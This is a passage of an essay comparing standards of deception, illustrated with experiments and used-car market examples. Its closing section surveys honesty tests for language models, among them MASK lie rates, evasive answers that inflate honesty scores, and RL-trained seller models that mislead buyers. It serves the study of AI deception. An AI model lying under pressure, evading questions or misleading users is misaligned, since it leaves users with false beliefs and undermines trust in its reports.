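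How deceptive people find a message seems to depend on the speaker's words as well. Before their main experiments, Alempaki and colleagues asked 201 people to rate possible messages from 1 ("not at all deceptive") to 7 ("very deceptive"). The direct lie got the highest rating, followed by feigned ignorance, the partial truth, silence and finally the truth.

The beliefs that the messages produce would give a different order. A receiver who applied Bayes's rule would hold the same belief after all three evasions, so Sobel's definition would treat them alike. The receivers in the third experiment were more likely to guess red after the partial truth than after feigned ignorance, so the partial truth should have been rated more deceptive if people were judging by actual effect. People probably rated feigned ignorance as more deceptive because it is false. Ordinary speakers don't separate lying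 from deception as cleanly as philosophers and economists do, though the specialists may have good reasons for the distinction.

### Expectations, and whether listeners hold them

Elmshauser and colleagues define deceiving as inducing an inaccurate belief, so their result supports the accuracy standard over the literal one but doesn't test the expectation standard. Testing the expectation standard would require keeping the words and the resulting belief the same and varying only what the sender was supposed to say.

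For example, an experimenter could have a computer toss a coin for each bad car to decide whether to tell the seller to call it "good" or "bad", and explain this procedure to the buyer beforehand. By Eilat and Neeman's definition, a seller who calls a bad car "good" deceives the buyer if the instruction was to say "bad", but not if it was to say "good". The other two standards treat these cases alike. If sellers were much more reluctant to say "good" against the instruction than when following it, that would be evidence that they mind deception as Eilat and Neeman define it. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

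Alempaki and colleagues' first experiment provides some indirect evidence. Senders who expected 10 percentage points more of the other senders to deceive were about 9 points more likely to deceive. We would expect this if people feel less bad about deception that is normal. But senders answered the question about others after choosing their own message, so some may have been making excuses. They were also estimating what other senders do, which isn't necessarily what receivers expect.

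The expectation standard also requires receivers to have a definite and consistent idea of what senders do. *Attempting to detect a lie* (Grabova, Nielsen and Weizsäcker, 2023) tested this with 251 participants. The sender knows which of two equally likely tables, A or B, applies, and tells the receiver one of the letters. The receiver then guesses the table. If he is right, he gets €12 and the sender gets €4, and if he is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. In equilibrium, both choose at random and the message carries no information.

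About two thirds of the senders told the truth, and about two thirds of the receivers followed the message. Grabova and colleagues also asked receivers to estimate how likely the message was to be true and how likely the sender thought they were to follow it. A receiver who thinks the sender expects to be believed should trust the sender less, because the sender then has more to gain from lying. Senders did lie more often when they thought the receiver would probably follow the message (42% of the time) than when they thought the receiver probably wouldn't (25%). But receivers who thought the sender expected to be believed followed the message 72% of the time, compared with 60% for those who thought the sender expected disbelief.

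The 2024 version of *Attempting to detect a lie*, by Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker, also reports what happened when people played the receiver after having played the sender. They followed the message only half the time, and the correlation between following it and thinking that the sender expected them to fell from 0.20 to 0.05. The two correlations don't differ significantly, however, so this is only a hint that the mistake fades with experience.

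These results make the expectation standard harder to apply outside a model. On average, receivers thought that 55% of messages were true, when 67% were. If we take 55% as the strategy they expected, senders lied less often than expected. Under Eilat and Neeman's formula, only the surplus of true messages would then count as deception, because those messages gave the receiver more confidence in the true table than the expected strategy would have. The accuracy standard is easier to apply to inconsistent listeners, since it depends on what they end up believing but not on whether those beliefs are consistent.

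### From what people mind to what deception is

The experiments suggest that people's motives are mixed. The vague reports in Sun and Papadokonstantaki's study and the partial truths in Alempaki and colleagues' study suggest that many people avoid false words for their own sake. Elmshauser and colleagues found that some people also avoid causing false beliefs, and will lie to do so. There is much weaker evidence that people specifically dislike departing from what the listener expects.

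These results don't establish which standard to use when judging a speaker. Someone who misleads a customer with a carefully chosen true sentence may feel fine about it, but the customer still ends up with a false belief. Saul could accept every one of these results and still hold that people are wrong to feel better about misleading than about lying. Webber could accept them too, and add that the feeling is useful because it keeps direct answers trustworthy. They disagree about whether the feeling is justified, and measuring its strength won't resolve that.

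A standard of deception can also be correct for people who don't care about meeting it. In Eilat and Neeman's model, α is zero for a seller with no conscience, so she loses nothing by deceiving people, but it would be strange to conclude that she never deceives anyone. Similarly, the FTC doesn't consider whether advertisers feel guilty when it decides whether an ad is deceptive.

The facts about what people object to matter more for predicting what they will do. A model of real speakers probably needs to include both an aversion to saying false things and an aversion to causing false beliefs, as Bertomeu and Cheynel's does, and should let people differ in the strength of each.

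*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* argues that if an employer asks workers for an explicit report, those who dislike lying enough will tell the truth even when they would otherwise have covered for a colleague. This can work only if people care what their words literally mean. In Eilat and Neeman's model, swapping the words changes nothing, so the wording of the question would make no difference.

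## How the choice of standard changes an assessment of honesty

Suppose an inspector has to report on how honest the sellers in a used-car market are. She can see what they said about each car and how the car turned out, and she can ask buyers how they understood the sellers' claims. Her verdict will depend heavily on which standard she uses.

### Five grades of car

In the first market she visits, cars come in five equally common grades, from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best). Every seller claims one grade above the car's true grade, except that sellers of grade 5 cars claim 5. The buyers know about this custom.

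| True grade | Seller's claim | What the buyer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | It is a 1 |
| 2 | 3 | It is a 2 |
| 3 | 4 | It is a 3 |
| 4 | 5 | It is a 4 or a 5, with equal chances |
| 5 | 5 | It is a 4 or a 5, with equal chances |

Four in five of these sellers lie, but no seller deceives anyone by the expectation standard, because each makes the claim that buyers expect for a car like hers. No seller deceives by Sobel's definition either. Buyers of the three lowest grades end up certain of the truth, and a buyer who hears "5" would have ruled out the true grade if he had heard anything lower. This assumes that buyers would take a claim of "1", which nobody makes, to mean grade 1. The market is a small version of Kartik's, and in both, more than one grade makes the highest claim.

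If the inspector instead measures how far the buyer's estimate is from the truth, as Bertomeu and Cheynel do, the sellers of grades 4 and 5 each mislead the buyer by half a grade, because he estimates 4.5 for both. The only seller who tells the literal truth therefore misleads him more than three of the four liars do.

Then a newcomer arrives with a grade 3 car and says that it is a 3. The buyer takes it for a 2. Unlike most sellers in this market, she is literally honest, but she has misled him. By Sobel's definition she deceives him, since saying "4" would have led him to the correct grade. By the expectation standard she deceives him too, since his belief is a whole grade too low. It would be odd to punish her when she is the one who loses money. And if she doesn't know the custom, she hasn't deceived him by Sobel's definition, which depends on how the speaker thinks her audience will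 respond.

The inspector might recommend that all sellers state their true grades. If they all started at once, and buyers knew it, every buyer would learn the exact grade. But suppose only half the sellers of each grade reform, and buyers can't tell which half. A claim of "3" then comes equally often from a reformed seller with a 3 and an exaggerating seller with a 2. The market becomes more honest by the literal standard, since the share of sellers who lie falls from 80% to 40%, but buyers know less about what they are buying, and their average squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.22.

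### A dealer's record

The second market has a single dealer, with 30 good cars and 60 bad ones. Buyers expect her to use the familiar strategy of calling all the good cars and half the bad ones good, so they are barely willing to buy when she calls a car good. She actually calls 45 of the bad cars good, instead of 30.

That makes 45 lies, all of which are also deceptions by Sobel's definition, because each of those buyers would have learned the truth if she had said "bad". By the expectation standard only 15 are deceptions, since buyers expected her to call 30 bad cars good.

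Those 15 excess lies harm the buyers. Buyers take all 75 cars that she calls good, but only 30 (40%) are good, so they make 45 mistakes. If they had ignored her and bought nothing, they would have made 30 mistakes by missing the 30 good cars. They would also have made 30 if she had done what they expected. The excess lies therefore make her advice harmful to these buyers, when it would otherwise have been useless. You can't see this change from the literal count, which only rises from 30 to 45.

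No single sale reveals the breach, however. Half of the cars the dealer calls good should turn out to be bad, and 60% actually do, so a buyer is only 1.2 times as likely to get a bad car from her as from a faithful dealer. If all 75 buyers pooled their results, they would count 30 good cars where they expected 37 or 38, and a faithful dealer would sell them that few or fewer by chance about 5% of the time. The inspector has stronger evidence because she can also check the cars that the dealer called bad. She finds that the dealer called 45 of the 60 bad cars good. If the dealer had tossed a fair coin for each bad car, a result that high would occur about once in 15,000 times.

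When the buyers compare notes, they test for calibration, as in Guo and Shmaya's model, but here they infer the 50% from the word "good" and what they know of the dealer. Eilat and Neeman point out that an equilibrium that is calibrated in Guo and Shmaya's sense is always credible in their own sense, though the reverse isn't true.

A dealer can pass this test and still cheat some of her customers. Suppose she shows half her stock to local people and half to tourists, with 15 good and 30 bad cars in each half. She tells the locals the truth and tells the tourists that every car is good. She calls 60 cars good in total, and half of them are, as buyers expect. But only a third of the tourists who hear "good" get a good car. To catch this, the inspector would have to check each group separately, and the inspector may not know which groups the dealer treats differently.

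Eilat and Neeman's formula compares each label with the result of the dealer's private lottery for that car, so 15 is only the smallest number of deceptions she can have committed. If she ignores the lottery and picks 45 bad cars at random to call good, about 30 of her labels will be wrong, with 22 or 23 cars called good that should have been "bad" and 7 or 8 called bad that should have been "good". Only she could know this, and her buyers would do no worse than if she had followed the lottery and then overruled it 15 times, so an outsider loses little by measuring only the excess.

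The excess also disappears without any change in her behaviour. Once buyers learn that only 40% of the cars she calls good are good, they expect her to call three quarters of the bad ones good. By the expectation standard she then no longer deceives them, although she still tells 45 lies. She does lose her customers, because a 40% chance of getting a good car isn't enough to make anyone buy. The town's car sellers kept their customers when they switched from telling the truth to calling half their bad cars good.

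### What an inspector has to find out

To count lies, the inspector has to know what "good" conventionally means and what the dealer believed about each car. If a careless mechanic had told the dealer that ten of the 45 cars were sound, she told 35 lies and made ten honest mistakes. Beliefs are hard to prove, and Sobel notes that anyone enforcing a law against lying would want to compare statements with the facts instead. This is much easier because the inspector only has to look at the car, but it makes the dealer answerable for her mechanic's errors.

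To apply Sobel's accuracy standard, the inspector has to know what each buyer believed after hearing the dealer and what the buyer would have believed if the dealer had said something else. She can learn the first by asking the buyer. To learn the second, she would have to run an experiment in which similar buyers hear different things, much as courts use control groups in advertising cases.

Some of the beliefs she needs may be about messages that nobody sends, like the unused phrase in the letters of recommendation. If buyers in the five-grade market would take a claim of "1" as a joke and conclude that the car is a 5, then every seller of a grade 5 car deceives her buyer by truthfully saying "5".

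Under the expectation standard, she doesn't have to make that guess, but she needs to know the expected strategy. She could look for it in at least three places, and may find different strategies there.

She could ask the buyers. Their answers may be inconsistent or simply wrong, as they were in Grabova and colleagues' experiment.

She could look at how dealers have behaved in the past, assuming buyers have noticed. This is the most practical method, but if she treats each dealer's own history as the strategy buyers expect, she can only detect changes in behaviour, so she would find no deception by a dealer who has always lied.

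Or she could use a published code of conduct. This gives her a definite strategy to compare the dealer with, and the dealer can't lower the standard by behaving badly for long enough. But buyers may never have read the code. If they already discount what dealers say, a dealer who starts following the code exactly will mislead them, like the newcomer with the grade 3 car.

### Clean records that help nobody

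A dealer can satisfy any of the three standards while being no use to her customers.

Under the literal standard, she can simply say of each car that it is either good or bad.

Under the expectation standard, she doesn't even have to say anything true. She can call all 90 cars good, which means telling 60 lies, without deceiving anyone, provided that buyers know she always does this. This is called babbling. She could get the same result faster by putting up a sign in the window to tell customers to ignore whatever she says about the cars. If they believe the sign, nothing she says afterwards can leave them with a belief they shouldn't have.

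Sobel's standard is harder to satisfy in this way because it depends on what the dealer could have said. If buyers would believe her if she said "bad", she deceives them by saying "either good or bad" of a bad car. But if they ignore everything she says, no message would have made their beliefs more accurate, so she deceives nobody by this standard, even if she lost their trust by deceiving people in the past.

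Most unhelpful speakers are less extreme than this. Suppose the sellers in the five-grade market agree to say only "1 or 2" or "3 or more", and buyers know it. Every claim is then both true and what buyers expect. By Sobel's definition, the sellers also aren't deceiving buyers if buyers wouldn't believe anything more exact. The table compares this arrangement with the others, assuming in each case that buyers know what sellers do.

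| What sellers say | Sellers who lie | Deceptions by the expectation standard | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact grade | none | none | 0 |
| One grade too high, up to 5 | 80% | none | 0.10 |
| Half exaggerate, half are plain | 40% | none | 0.22 |
| "1 or 2" or "3 or more" | none | none | 0.50 |
| "Between 1 and 5" | none | none | 2.00 |

The third column can be the same for a market where buyers learn everything and one where they learn nothing. Eilat and Neeman's definition was only meant to identify departures from a norm, so this isn't a defect in it. But someone who uses the definition to assess a market has to report separately how much information the norm conveys. Otherwise a seller who becomes more scrupulous can tell her buyers less without looking any worse, as happens in their car game when the cost of deception rises from 1 to 2.

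The literal count doesn't measure how well informed buyers are either. Buyers in the second row, where most sellers lie, are much better informed than those in the fourth, where none do.

The inspector could measure information in bits, as Martínez does for the heating engineer. When the dealer with 90 cars does what buyers expect, she conveys about 0.25 bits per car, out of the 0.92 needed to settle whether the car is good. Yet her buyers make 30 mistakes whether they listen to her or not. A less fussy buyer, who is willing to buy any car with at least a 25% chance of being good, would buy all 90 cars if he ignored her. He gains from listening because he avoids the 30 cars she calls bad. It therefore seems better to measure how much listeners gain by listening to the speaker rather than ignoring her, and to specify which listeners.

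A measure of information can't replace a standard of honesty, though. If the dealer calls 45 bad cars good, the word "bad" still identifies 15 bad cars with certainty, which would help someone who knew her real habits. But buyers who still believe that half of her "good" cars are good would do better to ignore her. The inspector needs to know both how much a well-informed listener could learn and whether actual listeners have been led to misread the messages.

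### Tests of language models

Researchers who test language models for honesty must also choose among these standards. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a version of the literal one. They ask a model a factual question three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no questions they add two indirect ones. If the model's answers agree, the researchers treat that answer as its belief. They then raise the same matter in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would undermine. An answer that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. A model with a mistaken belief can therefore be honest, like the dealer with the careless mechanic.

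In March 2025, Ren and colleagues reported results on 1,500 such cases. Among ten prominent models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

The MASK benchmark's honesty score is the share of cases in which a model doesn't lie, so a model that evades every question scores 100%. In the comments on *The MASK Benchmark*, the LessWrong post announcing the project, a reader proposed leaving out evasions and counting only clear truths and clear lies. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63% and most other models scored below 50%. One of the benchmark's creators replied that both measures were valid, and added that the benchmark also counts misleading omissions as evasion, although they manipulate what the user believes.

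Scores have risen a lot since then. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of figures that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. If these rates follow the benchmark's scoring, the comparable figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 73.4%. We can't tell from the rates alone how much of the improvement came from frank answers and how much from evasive ones.

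Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, use an accuracy standard. In one of their tasks, one model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and another plays the buyer. They measure how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs end up than they started, per seller turn. They use the buyer's prior beliefs as the baseline, a choice Sobel rejects.

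Twenty people rated 60 of these dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with this measure and 0.61 with a count of false statements, which suggests that people judging a whole conversation give considerable weight to what the listener ends up believing. The researchers also retrained a small model to score low on the measure. On the house task it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size, but its task success fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

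The listener in their formal model is naive and takes any stated fact as very probably true. With such a listener, the verdicts in the five-grade market would reverse. The seller who claims a 4 for a grade 3 car would count as misleading him, and the newcomer who says "3" would not. An accuracy standard with a naive listener is therefore close to a literal standard, though it gives more weight to falsehoods that change his mind.

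An earlier definition is closer to the measure of usefulness the inspector needed. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) defines a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better by acting on his prior beliefs. Summed over the dealer's whole stock, the score is zero when she does what buyers expect and 15 when she calls 45 bad cars good. In a study with 50 people, a measure combining the listener's beliefs and his results matched human ratings of deception better than either did alone.

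Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the relevant public information and has had enough time to think. Tarsney does not use the truth as the standard because a system could then hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects and still claim to be honest, on the grounds that hiding it gave people a more accurate view of the vaccine's safety.

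The definition works best for questions that public records can settle. Nobody has published the dealer's inspection reports, so even a fully briefed buyer would give each of her cars a one-third chance of being good. Taken literally, the definition would make it deceptive for the dealer to call a good car good. Tarsney also estimates that testing one model directly would take thousands of hours of human work, and proposes training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context.

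None of these tests uses the expectation standard, and Tarsney gives a reason to be wary of it here. People tolerate a lawyer's professed confidence in a client partly because they expect it and can adjust for it. They may not be able to adjust for systems that produce enormous amounts of persuasive material tailored to each reader.

Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to purely behavioural definitions like Tarsney's. The full paper, under the name Thormann (2026), gives the example of a model trained on forum posts falsely claiming that there is a seahorse emoji. The model tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a post as proof. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although it agrees with what the model's internal states represent as true and wouldn't count as a lie on MASK.

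Berger's definition of strategic deception requires the system to have internal states that work like beliefs and desires. One state must represent the claim as false, and others must lead the system to act so that the listener will believe the claim. To apply this definition, researchers would have to look inside the model, and they disagree about whether current methods identify anything like a belief.

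Tarsney answers that a persuasive system can be dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head", and the user who now believes in the seahorse emoji is equally wrong whether the model was mistaken or knew the right answer. The cause still matters to anyone trying to fix the model. Better information would correct the mistake about the emoji, but it would not help a model that already has the right answer and gives the wrong one.
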